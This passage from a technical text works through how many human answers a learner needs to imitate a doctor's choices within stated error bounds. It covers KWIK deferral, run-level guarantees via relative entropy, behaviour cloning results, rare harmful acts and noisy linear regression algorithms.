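(1/(2 × 0.05²)) ln(2 × 40/0.01) = 200 × ln 8,000 ≈ 1,797.4,

so the doctor answers 1,798 times in each situation, or 71,920 times in all. Without sharing δ, 1,060 answers per situation would be enough for each one separately, and 42,400 in all. But each of the 40 estimates could then fail with probability 0.01, and the guarantee would allow at least one of them to be wrong in up to a third of all runs.

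The count per situation grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. With 4,000 situations it is 2,719, about 50% more than with 40. The total grows slightly faster than the number of situations, and with 4,000 it is almost 10.9 million. Having more possible answers raises both counts. With ten antibiotics in each of 40 situations, counting sets gives 3,046 answers per situation and 121,840 in all.

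These totals are upper limits, because the learner defers only when a situation occurs. If only 12 of the 40 situations come up, the doctor answers at most 21,576 times. Suppose instead that ten common situations make up 90% of 100,000 cases, with 9,000 cases each, and the other 30 share the remaining 10,000 equally. The doctor answers 17,980 of the common cases and all 10,000 rare ones. The imitator handles the other 72,020. It would not commit on any rare situation until about 540,000 cases had passed.

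The total number of deferrals measures how much work the doctor may have to do, and the number per situation determines how soon the imitator becomes useful in each one. If a situation comes up 30 times a year, the doctor has to handle it for 60 years before the imitator can.

The guarantee also holds for adaptive inputs, where the order in which situations arrive may depend on the doctor's earlier answers. The answers in each situation are still independent draws from the same distribution. If a situation stops coming up before the learner has enough answers, the learner never commits to a prediction for it.

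The designer often doesn't know beforehand how many situations there will be. The designer can then divide δ as for repeated checks, giving the j-th new situation a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). With two possible answers, the first situation needs 1,199 answers and the fortieth needs 2,541. All 40 situations together need about 87,300, roughly a fifth more than if the designer had known the number of situations.

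When many features define a situation, treating every situation as unrelated to the others requires too many answers. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 different situations, and learning them all separately takes up to 2.5 million answers. A learner can reduce this number by sharing data between similar situations, but that requires an assumption about how they are related.

### Answers with several parts

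An answer made up of several smaller choices can have many possible values. A doctor can tick the boxes on a 20-box order form in 2²⁰ ways, slightly more than a million. Dice learning over all these combinations would take about 105 million answers at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

If the doctor decides on each box independently, a designer can use output combination, which runs a coin learner for each box and multiplies their predictions. Balsubramani mentions such combinations among the standard ways of building larger KWIK learners. In the simplest analysis, the errors of the m boxes add up, so each coin learner needs an accuracy of ε/m. For 20 boxes this takes 663,524 answers, which all the coin learners share because each answer covers the whole form.

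The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a much better count, because the divergence between two combined distributions is the sum of the divergences for their independent parts. For one box, the divergence between the observed frequency and the true probability is x or more with probability at most 2e^(−Tx). If it stays below x for every box, the total is at most mx, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √(mx/2). Setting this equal to ε and giving each box a share of δ leads to

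T = (m/(2ε²)) ln(2m/δ).

The count is 33,177 for 20 boxes. It grows roughly with the number of boxes, while the number of ways to fill in the form doubles with each extra box.

The saving depends on independence. Suppose the doctor orders two tests together for half of the patients and neither test for the other half. Two perfect coin learners each predict a probability of one half. Multiplying their predictions gives a probability of one half that a patient gets exactly one test, which never happens, and the total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.5. More data would not help, because the true rule is outside the hypothesis class. The designer has to treat the two boxes as one part with four possible values.

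### Free-text answers

Free text makes n far too large for any of these counts. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Output combination doesn't help, because the words of a sentence depend on one another.

If replies can have any length, the number of possible answers is infinite. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), no fixed number of samples is then enough to learn every distribution. The number needed depends on how the person's answers are distributed, which is unknown when learning starts.

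Even a limit on that spread helps little. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions Under ℓ1 Loss*, studied distributions whose entropy is at most H. Entropy measures spread and equals ln n when n answers are equally likely. For large numbers of samples T, the worst-case summed error is about 2H/ln T for raw frequencies and H/ln T for the best possible method, so halving the error requires squaring the number of samples. An entropy of 3 corresponds to about 20 equally likely replies. By this rough rule, getting within 0.05 in total variation would take about 10¹³ answers even with the best method. If the learner had a list of the 20 replies, 3,694 answers would be enough. The worst case is so much harder because it includes people who usually give the same reply but occasionally give one of an enormous number of others.

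A designer who needs less than the whole distribution can avoid the dependence on n. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,981 answers are enough to estimate the averages of 100 scores to within 0.05 each, however many replies are possible, provided the designer chooses the scores before seeing the answers. Kakade describes a similar effect in planning, where a model can be a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities and still be good enough to find a near-optimal plan. For numerical answers such as doses, Canonne cites an inequality that covers the share of doses at or below every amount at once. With it, 1,060 answers are enough, the same number as for a single coin, even if the dose can take any value. But this standard is much weaker than total variation. Suppose the doctor's doses are spread evenly over the 100 whole numbers from 401 to 500 mg, and an imitator's doses are spread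 the same way but half a milligram higher. The share of doses at or below any given amount then differs by at most 0.01, but the two never prescribe the same dose, so they are as far apart as possible in total variation.

For free text, the designer can sort replies into a few categories. For example, a person who handles requests might approve, refuse, ask for more information or refer the request to a colleague. With these four possible answers, counting sets gives 1,476 per situation. The imitator can then match how often the person gives each answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover what it writes in the reply.

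## Setting the accuracy for a whole run of choices

The counts so far keep each prediction within ε of the doctor's rate. But people who rely on an imitator usually care about a whole run of choices, such as a week of patients or a course of treatment, and an error too small to matter in one choice may matter when it is repeated a hundred times.

Total variation distance can compare whole runs as well as single choices. Each outcome is then a complete run, with every record that came up and every choice that followed. If the distance between the doctor's runs and the imitator's is at most 0.1, the probability of any event in a run, such as ordering more than 80 tests for 100 patients, differs by at most 0.1. If a fair coin decides whether an observer sees a run by the doctor or the imitator, the observer can then identify the source at most 55% of the time.

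### Adding up the errors

If every choice is within ε of the doctor's, a run of H choices is within Hε. To prove this, suppose the doctor and the imitator treat the same patients, and one random number between 0 and 1 determines both their choices each time. If the doctor's rate is 0.7 and the imitator's is 0.701, the doctor orders the test when the number is below 0.7 and the imitator when it is below 0.701. Each still orders at their own rate, and they differ only when the number falls between 0.7 and 0.701, which has probability 0.001. With more than two possible answers, a similar construction makes the probability that they differ equal to the total variation distance.

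As long as the two have agreed, they face the same situation, and each patient can respond to both in the same way. The probability that they disagree anywhere in H choices is therefore at most Hε. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if they disagreed somewhere, so its probability differs between the two runs by at most Hε.

The argument requires each prediction to be accurate given everything so far in the run. Suppose a doctor orders the test for every second patient. An imitator that orders it with probability one half has the right rate, but it almost never produces a strictly alternating run, so the distance between its runs and the doctor's is nearly 1. Including the previous choice in the input fixes this. Deferrals add no error, because the doctor makes those choices. If the imitator defers on 40 of 100 choices, the bound is 60ε.

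For a run of 100 choices and a total distance of 0.1, ε has to be 0.001. At δ = 0.01, the coin formula requires 2,649,159 answers for each situation with two possible answers. Knowing ε alone gives no better bound on the total distance. For example, if the doctor always orders the test and the imitator leaves it out for one patient in 1,000, 9.5% of the imitator's runs contain an omission, so the total distance is about 0.095.

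### A sharper bound from relative entropy

The doctor who always orders the test is an unusual case, because a single omission identifies the imitator. If the doctor orders it half the time and the imitator 51% of the time, no single choice does much to distinguish them. Over 100 patients, the imitator orders one extra test on average, while chance typically shifts the number of tests by about five.

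Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, captures this difference. For two distributions P and Q over the same choices, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over all choices a.

Relative entropy is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. So the relative entropy between the doctor's runs and the imitator's is the sum of the relative entropies of the single choices, each averaged over the possible earlier steps of the doctor's run. The patients' responses add nothing, because they follow the same probabilities in both. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain rule to study programs that write text one symbol at a time, where an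 error in one symbol can affect everything that follows.

As with the 20-box order form, Pinsker's inequality converts the sum back into total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

For a doctor who orders half the time, an error of ε gives a relative entropy of about 2ε² per choice. Over H choices the total is about 2Hε², so Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by about ε√H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 0.1, and the actual distance is about 0.08. Adding up the errors would give a bound of 1, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. The designer has to add the relative entropies before taking the square root, because applying Pinsker's inequality to each choice and adding the results would give Hε again.

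An accuracy of 0.01 takes 26,492 answers, a hundredth of the previous count. If the doctor's rate p is not one half, the relative entropy per choice is about ε²/(2p(1 − p)), and the bound on the run becomes ε√H/(2√(p(1 − p))). At p = 0.7 this bound is only 9% larger than at one half.

### When some choices are rare

The bound gets much worse as p approaches 0 or 1. If the doctor makes an exception for 1% of patients and the imitator for 2%, the error is still 0.01, but over 100 choices the distance between the runs is about 0.33. If the imitator never makes an exception, the distance is 0.63. The relative entropy is then infinite, because the imitator gives probability zero to something the doctor does.

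A learner that uses raw frequencies can easily assign zero probability to an outcome that can occur. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that if a coin lands heads with probability p, a learner that sees at most 1/p tosses has a substantial chance of seeing no heads.

Adding a constant to every count avoids the problem. Arnon and colleagues show that with a constant of one, the expected relative entropy after T answers from n possible ones is at most (n − 1)/(T + 1), in natural logarithms. For runs of 100 choices, 4,999 answers are enough to keep the run's distance at or below 0.1 on average when there are two possible answers, and 44,999 are enough when there are ten antibiotics to choose from. But this bound holds only on average over possible learning data, which is weaker than the KWIK guarantee, which has to hold with probability 1 − δ.

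For two possible answers, raw frequencies can also meet that guarantee if the designer measures relative entropy in the other direction, with the imitator's distribution first. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, but Pinsker's inequality holds for both. In this direction, a frequency of zero doesn't make the relative entropy infinite, and the bound of 2e^(−Tx) used for each box of the order form applies whatever the doctor's rate is. A limit of x = 0.0002 per choice keeps a run of 100 choices within √(100 × 0.0002/2) = 0.1 and requires ln(200)/0.0002 answers, which is again 26,492.

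So the same 26,492 answers are enough for a doctor who rarely makes exceptions. As with rarely chosen antibiotics, estimates of rare choices have smaller errors. For an exception rate of 1%, the error is typically about 0.0006. A designer who wants a guarantee for whole runs should state it as a limit on relative entropy, because a guarantee of ε = 0.01 would also allow a much worse estimator.

For a run distance of τ, the count is H ln(2/δ)/(2τ²). The table compares it with the count from adding up the errors, for τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

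| Choices in a run | Answers needed when errors add up | Answers needed with relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,492 | 2,650 |
| 100 | 2,649,159 | 26,492 |
| 1,000 | about 265 million | 264,916 |

With 40 situations sharing δ, a run of 100 choices takes 44,936 answers per situation. The guarantee then covers any mixture of those situations.

The designer has to decide how long a run should be. The guarantee applies separately to each run of 100 choices, however many runs there are. But if the doctor orders a test half the time and the imitator 51% of the time, an observer who sees 10,000 choices can tell which of the two made them about 84% of the time. This may not matter if the user cares only about how many tests the imitator orders, because an accuracy of 0.01 limits the average difference to one test per 100 patients in runs of any length. Even ε = 0.1, which takes 265 answers,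 limits it to ten tests per 100. A run-level guarantee is worth the extra answers it takes when choices interact, as when several visits make up one patient's treatment.

### Learning from recorded runs

The 26,492 answers amount to about 265 recorded runs of 100 choices each. The number of runs is also about 265 for runs of 1,000 choices. It doesn't depend on their length, because longer runs also contain more examples.

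Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a much more general version of this. They study behaviour cloning, in which a learner fits a rule to recorded runs of an expert and then acts alone. Their learner picks the rule that gives the recorded choices the highest probability. If the hypothesis class Π is finite and contains the expert's rule, then after n runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

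D_H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here D_H is the Hellinger distance between P, the distribution of the expert's runs, and Q, the distribution of the learner's. Its square is the sum of (√P(r) − √Q(r))² over all runs r, and total variation distance is at most D_H. With 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.01, 2,303 runs are enough to bring D_H down to 0.1 or less, whatever their length and whether or not the expert randomizes. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance because it stays bounded even when a rule gives a recorded choice a probability close to zero, while relative entropy can grow without limit.

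This contradicts a common view that errors in behaviour cloning grow with the square of the run length. The usual reasoning, described in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022), is that one mistake takes the learner into situations the expert never visited, where it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the run. The paper gives a worst-case loss in total payoff proportional to H²/n. The results are compatible because Swamy and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at each step. A class that allows this has about H times as many parameters, so ln|Π| grows with H. Foster and colleagues remove the dependence on H only when the same rule, or the same parameters, apply throughout the run.

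Experts who randomize are harder to match when payoffs add up over a run. Suppose a run has H choices, each earning up to 1. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can keep its shortfall in total payoff below a fixed amount using a number of runs proportional to H if the expert never randomizes, and to H² if the expert does. They prove that no learner can avoid the H² in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during its own runs and has only two candidate rules to choose from.

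The H² arises, for example, when the first choice in each run determines whether every later step gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the expert makes that choice at random. After n runs, the learner's estimate of this one probability is typically off by about 1/√n, which leads to a loss of H/√n in total reward. Keeping this loss fixed as H grows therefore requires n to grow with H². If the expert always made the same first choice, the learner could learn it from a single run. If no single choice can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, a constant multiple of H runs is again enough. A doctor whose test orders affect only the patient being tested is roughly in this situation.

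Foster and colleagues also tested their result on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with payoffs scaled to stay the same as runs got longer. The learner's shortfall didn't increase with run length in these tests, but it did in a bracket-closing task. They attribute that increase to the more complex rule that longer sequences require. The walker experiment doesn't test the theory for randomizing experts, because its expert always played the average of its action distribution.

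The guarantee for recorded runs is weaker than the KWIK guarantee in that it limits only the average error on runs like those in the record. If a situation comes up in 1% of runs, the learner can be completely wrong about it and add only about 0.01 to the total distance. If that situation later becomes common, the guarantee no longer applies. A KWIK learner would defer in that situation until it had enough answers.

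*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where the true rule is outside the hypothesis class. The fitted rule's squared Hellinger distance from the true rule can then be larger than the best available rule's by a factor of order H, the number of choices in a run. Ignoring constants, if the best rule is at a distance of 0.05, the learner can end up at 0.5 for runs of 100 choices. Any method that minimizes a sum of losses over single choices has this problem, including methods that question the expert during learning. A known estimator avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical. Maximum likelihood also rejects the best rule if that rule gives probability zero to even one recorded choice, however well it fits the rest.

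Continuous choices, such as steering angles, need separate treatment. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the log-loss guarantee becomes vacuous for them, even if the expert never randomizes.

Foster and colleagues conclude that, in general, questioning the expert during the learner's own runs can't reduce the number of runs needed. But they count a whole annotated run as one unit. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single answers, as a KWIK bound does. Their learner acts for a whole run, picks one situation from it at random and asks the expert only about that one. If the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss, this method needs fewer answers than behaviour cloning needs recorded choices, which saves the expert effort unless answering a question takes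 much more effort than recording a choice. On several simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many answers. The proof covers only experts who never randomize, so it doesn't establish the same saving for experts whose choices vary.

Asking can make a much larger difference when the aim is to remove a person's slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees an expert who slips with probability η at each step, but has to match the expert's behaviour without the slips. In the worst case, the number of recorded runs it needs grows like (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of choices in a run, even if the learner knows how often the slips occur and what they look like. One reason is that some situations may arise only after a run without slips. At a slip rate of 5%, only one run in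 169 has no slips in its first 100 choices. If the learner can question the same expert in the situations the learner itself reaches, the number of runs it needs grows no faster than H².

Sriraman and colleagues also tested this with small language models that added 31 numbers step by step. The expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each symbol and wrote only random symbols after its first error. The model learned nothing from recorded runs, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while their own method, which uses queries about the learner's runs, reached perfect accuracy. An imitator meant to reproduce the person's variation doesn't face this difficulty, because its target is the behaviour it observes.

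### Acts the human almost never commits

Suppose a doctor makes a seriously harmful choice, such as ordering a lethal dose, once in a million choices. An imitator that does so once in a hundred choices is still within ε = 0.01. Over 100 choices, the doctor has a 0.01% chance of doing it at least once, and the imitator has a 63% chance. Reducing ε to 0.001 still allows a 9.5% chance, so even a run distance of 0.1 offers little protection. Under a limit on additive error, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 counts the same as a rise from 0.5 to about 0.6, although a user would regard them very differently.

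The alternative is relative accuracy, which requires the estimate to be within a fraction ε of p itself. The learner then has to see the act often enough to estimate its rate. It needs on the order of 1/ε² occurrences, and each takes 1/p answers on average, so the total is of order 1/(pε²). A standard version of the Chernoff bound gives

T = 3 ln(2/δ)/(pε²).

When p is one in a million and δ = 0.01, estimating it to within 50% takes about 64 million answers, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 1.6 billion. The doctor would also have to commit the harmful act dozens of times during learning.

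Relative accuracy also rules out a KWIK bound that works for every p. However many answers the designer chooses, some act may be too rare to appear among them, and the learner then can't tell a rate of one in a billion from one in ten billion. The designer could require relative accuracy only above some minimum rate, but the most harmful acts may well be rarer than that.

Copying only observed choices gives much better protection without needing more answers. An imitator that samples from raw frequencies never does anything it hasn't seen the doctor do in that situation. The chance that a one-in-a-million act appears among 26,492 answers is about 2.6%. If it appears once, the imitator repeats it with probability 1/26,492 each time, which gives a chance of 0.38% over 100 choices. The imitator commits the act in that situation exactly as often as the doctor when averaged over all the answers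 it might have learned from, because a frequency equals the true probability on average. This holds even though any single estimate has a large relative error, since it is zero in the great majority of cases and far too high in the rest.

Adding one to every count removes this protection. Suppose a form allows 1,000 possible answers and the doctor only ever gives ten of them. After 26,492 answers, an imitator that samples from the adjusted frequencies will choose an answer the doctor never gave 3.6% of the time. Over 100 choices, the chance of at least one such answer is about 97%. So an adjustment that keeps relative entropy finite may be harmful when the imitator samples from its predictions. A designer can use the adjusted frequencies to assess accuracy and still restrict the imitator to observed choices.

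Copying observed choices also prevents a learner from taking an action the expert never took just to reproduce a chance pattern in the data. Swamy and colleagues describe an expert who always takes the same action, which leads to each of two states half the time. In a small set of records, one state happens to come up more often. A learner that tries to match the overall statistics may take a different action because it leads back to the more frequent state. In their illustration, an aircraft flies through trees too often because a few of the demonstrated flights went through them by chance. Their method, replay estimation, corrects the statistics by repeating the expert's recorded actions in a simulator. In its basic form, it stops a simulated run when it reaches a situation that the records don't cover.

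This protection covers only acts that are harmful in themselves. If the input leaves out a fact that the doctor relies on, such as a penicillin allergy, the imitator can still give a familiar drug to a patient it will harm. Choices that are safe separately can also be harmful together, such as prescribing two drugs that interact, unless the input for the second prescription includes the first.

The protection also weakens as the number of situations grows. Across 40 situations with 26,492 answers each, the doctor gives more than a million answers, and the chance that at least one is the one-in-a-million act is about 65%. The imitator would then occasionally repeat that act in the situation where it occurred. Some imitators, including Cohen and colleagues', aim to bound the probability of rare events directly.

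## Generalizing across situations with noisy linear regression

With ten yes-or-no features, learning every situation separately can take 2.5 million answers. Linear regression needs less data if each feature changes the output by a fixed amount. Suppose a doctor orders a blood test for 10% of younger patients without a fever. Being over 60 adds 20 percentage points to this rate, and a fever adds 30. The doctor then orders the test for 60% of patients over 60 with a fever, and a learner can work this out without having seen such a patient.

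In general, an input x is a list of d numbers, and the target is the weighted sum θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. The learner knows x but not the weights θ. One of the d numbers can be fixed at 1, so that its weight represents the base rate.

### Exact outputs, and what noise does to them

If the outputs are exact, the learner can store each input it defers on, along with its output. When a new input is a weighted sum of stored inputs, its output is the same weighted sum of the stored outputs. The input for the patient over 60 with a fever is "over 60" plus "fever" minus "neither", so the rate is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6. The learner defers only on inputs it can't build from the stored ones, which happens at most d times because d independent inputs are enough to build all the others. The KWIK bound is therefore d, whatever ε and δ are. Li and colleagues' path-finding learner works this way.

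With noisy outputs, d independent inputs are no longer enough. Suppose the rate is a constant plus a multiple of the patient's age, and the learner has estimated it at ages 60 and 61, each with a typical error of 0.05. The rate at age 80 is 20 times the rate at 61 minus 19 times the rate at 60. The same weights apply to the errors, so the typical error at 80 is 0.05 × √(20² + 19²), or about 1.4, and the prediction is useless. At age 60.5 the weights are one half each, and the typical error is only about 0.035. The learner therefore has to work out how much each new prediction would amplify the noise in its data.

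### Strehl and Littman's algorithm

Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first KWIK algorithm for this problem. They assume that the input x and the weights θ, as vectors, have length at most 1, and that outputs lie between −1 and 1. Other finite limits only require rescaling. The inputs may depend on all earlier inputs and outputs. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

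1. It takes the matrix X, whose rows are the inputs on which it has deferred, and finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XᵀX. The eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the past inputs in that direction, so it measures how much evidence the learner has there. Directions with an eigenvalue of at least 1 count as well covered.
2. It computes q̄, a list of weights on the past inputs that reproduces the part of x in the well-covered directions. The length of q̄ measures how much noise would enter the prediction. If the learner has seen the same input m times, each weight is 1/m and the length is 1/√m, so a length of 0.1 is as good as an average of 100 answers.
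3. It computes v̄, the part of x in the remaining directions, where the learner has hardly any data.
4. If the length of q̄ is at most α₁ and the length of v̄ is at most α₂, it finds the weights θ̂ that fit the past answers with the smallest sum of squared errors, among all weights of length at most 1. It then predicts θ̂·x.
5. Otherwise it defers, and adds x and the human's answer to its data.

The limit on the length of θ̂ matters in the directions with little data, where the data alone would allow any weights at all.

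Two lemmas show that the predictions are accurate. Suppose the algorithm makes a prediction that is off by more than ε. Let Δ² be the sum, over the past inputs, of the squared differences between what θ̂ and θ predict. One lemma bounds the error on the new input by

‖q̄‖Δ + 2‖v̄‖.

The well-covered part of x is a weighted sum of past inputs, so θ̂ can have a large error there only if it also has a large error on those inputs. In the other directions, the error is at most 2‖v̄‖, because two vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2. Strehl and Littman set α₂ = ε/4, so this term is at most ε/2. The total error can then exceed ε only if Δ exceeds ε/(2α₁).

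The other lemma shows that weights with such a large Δ would fit the data badly. For any fixed candidate, if Δ² is at least 2√(8m ln(2/δ′)) + z after m answers, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ′ its summed squared error exceeds that of the true weights by more than z. θ̂ minimizes the squared error, so it can't be such a candidate. Because θ̂ depends on the data, the proof applies the lemma to a fine grid of candidates and adds up the failure probabilities. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so ln(1/δ′) grows in proportion to d.

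This determines α₁. The algorithm defers on the order of d/α₁² times, ignoring logarithms, and Δ² has to exceed roughly √(md). Combining the two gives an α₁ of about ε²/d and a total of

Õ(d³/ε⁴)

deferrals, where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, α₁ is about 0.00025, so each prediction needs as much evidence as an average of 16 million answers.

Much of this comes from the lemma about the fit, which allows for noise of order √m in the comparison between θ̂ and θ, as if every answer mattered equally. But an answer helps to distinguish the two only to the extent that their predictions for it differ. The noise is therefore of order Δ, and a Δ² of order d is enough. With that correction, α₁ can be about ε/√d, and the number of deferrals falls to order d²/ε².

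### Faster algorithms and the inputs they allow

Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2012, first presented in 2009) simplified the algorithm in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*. Their learner uses ridge regression, which adds the identity matrix I to XᵀX. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary answer of zero in each of the d directions, and it makes the solution unique and pulls it slightly towards zero. The learner keeps only the matrix Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹ and a list of d numbers, and defers when the length of Qx is at least a threshold α. The trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries) starts at d, stays positive and falls by at least α²/2 with each deferral, so the learner defers at most 2d/α² times. The proof sets α at about ε², which gives a bound of order d/ε⁴.

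This would be an improvement by a factor of about d², but the proof doesn't establish it for a KWIK learner with adaptive inputs. The prediction error contains a weighted sum of past noise, which the proof bounds with Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent results. Azuma's inequality requires each weight to be fixed before its noise term arrives, but these weights also depend on later inputs, which an adversary can choose after seeing the early noise. The proof also uses the fall in the trace of Q to bound the number of risky predictions, but Q changes only when the learner defers. Walsh and colleagues claim gains only in computation and storage in the abstract of their technical report, and Li and colleagues describe the number of deferrals as on par with Strehl and Littman's in the 2011 version of their paper. The computational gain is real, since the work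 per step no longer grows with the amount of data.

In *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009) reduced the number of deferrals to order d/ε² for inputs fixed beforehand. An adversary may choose the inputs, but they can't depend on the human's answers. The weights on the noise are therefore fixed too, so an ordinary Hoeffding-type bound applies to each prediction. Let r = xᵀA⁻¹x, where A = I + XᵀX and X includes the new input x. The error is within about √(2r ln(2/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. The learner defers when this bound is too large. The sum of r over all N deferrals is at most d ln(1 + N/d). Ignoring logarithms, each deferral adds at least order ε² to this sum, so N is at most of order d/ε².

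This isn't quite a KWIK bound, because each prediction needs its own share of δ, which is δ/(t(t + 1)) at step t. The number of deferrals can therefore grow with the logarithm of the run length. At δ = 0.01, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the main logarithm by about 70%. The condition on the inputs limits the result more than this growth does. It may hold for a doctor who sees a new patient each time, but not for a course of treatment in which each decision affects the patient's next visit.

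No method can do much better than order d/ε², because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state a matching lower bound. For example, if each of the d features marks one of d unrelated situations, the regression has to learn the biases of d separate coins. They also point out that a learner can't reach the bound by asking all its questions at the start, since an adversary could present only uninformative inputs then.

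They tested the algorithm on 10,000 random points on a circle, with two features and δ = 0.1. The largest error stayed below ε for every setting they tried, and the number of questions grew roughly with 1/ε². They called the algorithm "dramatically underconfident" because its predictions were much more accurate than the guarantee required. They used a looser rule for their later tests on real data.

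*Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2010) allows adaptive inputs, but its learner has the easier task of predicting only which of two answers is more likely. It asks when it can't tell. The number of questions is of order d²/ε², plus the number of inputs on which the two answers are almost equally likely. If a doctor orders a test half the time, this learner may keep asking indefinitely, whereas a learner of probabilities can stop once it has established that the rate is near one half.

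### A bound for adaptive inputs

A result in Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, gives a bound that holds for adaptive inputs and doesn't depend on the run length. They studied programs that choose among options with uncertain rewards, so the inputs naturally depended on earlier results. The matrix is V = λI + XᵀX, with a positive number λ set by the designer, and θ̂ is the ridge estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate satisfies

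‖θ̂ − θ‖_V ≤ β, where β = R √(2 ln(det(V)^(1/2) / (δ det(λI)^(1/2)))) + S√λ,

after every answer. Here ‖u‖_V is √(uᵀVu), S is a limit on the length of θ, and R measures the size of the noise. For answers recorded as 0 or 1, R is one half, by the same step that gave the factor e^(λ²/8) in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. The bound is called self-normalized because V, which measures the error, comes from the same inputs as the estimate. Directions with more data therefore have a stricter limit. The noise only has to average zero given everything before it, so the inputs may depend on earlier answers.

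To turn this into a KWIK learner, let w = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is small when past inputs cover x well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error at x is at most βw. The learner defers when βw > ε, so every prediction it makes has error at most ε. The bound on θ̂ covers all inputs at once, so we don't have to divide δ among the predictions.

The determinant of V limits the number of deferrals. Each deferral multiplies it by 1 + w², which is more than 1 + ε²/β². If all inputs have length at most 1, N deferrals can't raise it above (1 + N/(dλ))^d times its starting value. Taking logarithms gives

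N ln(1 + ε²/β²) ≤ d ln(1 + N/(dλ)).

For small ε, the logarithm on the left is close to ε²/β². The logarithm of the determinant and β² can each grow in proportion to d, so the number of deferrals is Õ(d²/ε²). One factor of d comes from the number of directions, and the other from covering them all with a single bound.

The orders for ten features and ε = 0.05, with constants and logarithms left out, are:

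| Order | Inputs for which the bound holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d³/ε⁴ | adaptive | 160 million |
| d/ε⁴ | not established for adaptive inputs | 1.6 million |
| d²/ε² | adaptive | 40,000 |
| d/ε² | fixed beforehand, with a logarithmic dependence on run length | 4,000 |

The constants and logarithms make a large difference. With R = ½, S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the inequality allows about 2.25 million deferrals, over 50 times the 40,000 in the table. The learner would defer that often only on an unusual sequence in which nearly every input is barely uncertain enough to ask about. If the inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly over the ten directions, the learner defers about 150,000 times under the same rule.

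With only ten yes-or-no features, regression may not reduce the number of answers needed in the worst case. It needs an eleventh number for the base rate, and rescaling the inputs to length 1 makes the weights longer. This raises the limit to about 3.3 million answers, compared with 2.5 million for learning all 1,024 situations separately. With 20 features, the limit is about 13 million answers for regression and 4 billion for separate learning.

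Walsh and colleagues tested their regression learner in a simulated stock-trading task, where an agent saw only the total reward from all the stocks it held. Over 20 runs of 250 steps, their learner found a good policy sooner than Strehl and Littman's, and a learner with a separate estimate for each situation took far longer. But they set the deferral thresholds by hand to 1, far above the values their proof requires for small errors, so the experiment is better evidence for sharing data between situations than for the guarantee.

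### From regression to choice probabilities

Regression suits yes-or-no choices because the mean of an answer recorded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. The learner's prediction of the mean therefore estimates the doctor's rate. The noise varies with the rate, but the bound still holds as long as the size of the noise is limited.

When there are more than two possible answers, the learner runs one regression per answer. For each antibiotic, it records 1 if the doctor chose that drug and 0 otherwise. All the regressions use the same inputs, so they share the matrix V and defer at the same time. Requiring each of ten estimates to be within 0.01 would guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.05, but would take roughly 25 times as many answers from the doctor as requiring each to be within 0.05.

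Counting sets of answers works much better here too. The probability of any set of antibiotics is the sum of their individual probabilities, so it is also linear in the features, and we can estimate it by summing their estimates. Applying the bound to all 2¹⁰ sets, each with its share of δ, keeps the estimates for all of them within ε at once. If S = 1 holds for each set's weights, the limit rises only from 2.25 million to about 2.5 million.

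The estimates may not form a distribution. For three drugs, they could be 0.62, 0.45 and −0.07. Replacing the negative number with zero and dividing by the new total gives 0.58, 0.42 and 0. The replacement never increases the error, because the true probabilities aren't negative, but the division can. Together the two steps at most double the limit on total variation distance, so a designer who wants a limit of 0.05 after them should aim for 0.025 before. With two answers, the learner can estimate one rate and cut it off at 0 and 1, which never increases the error.

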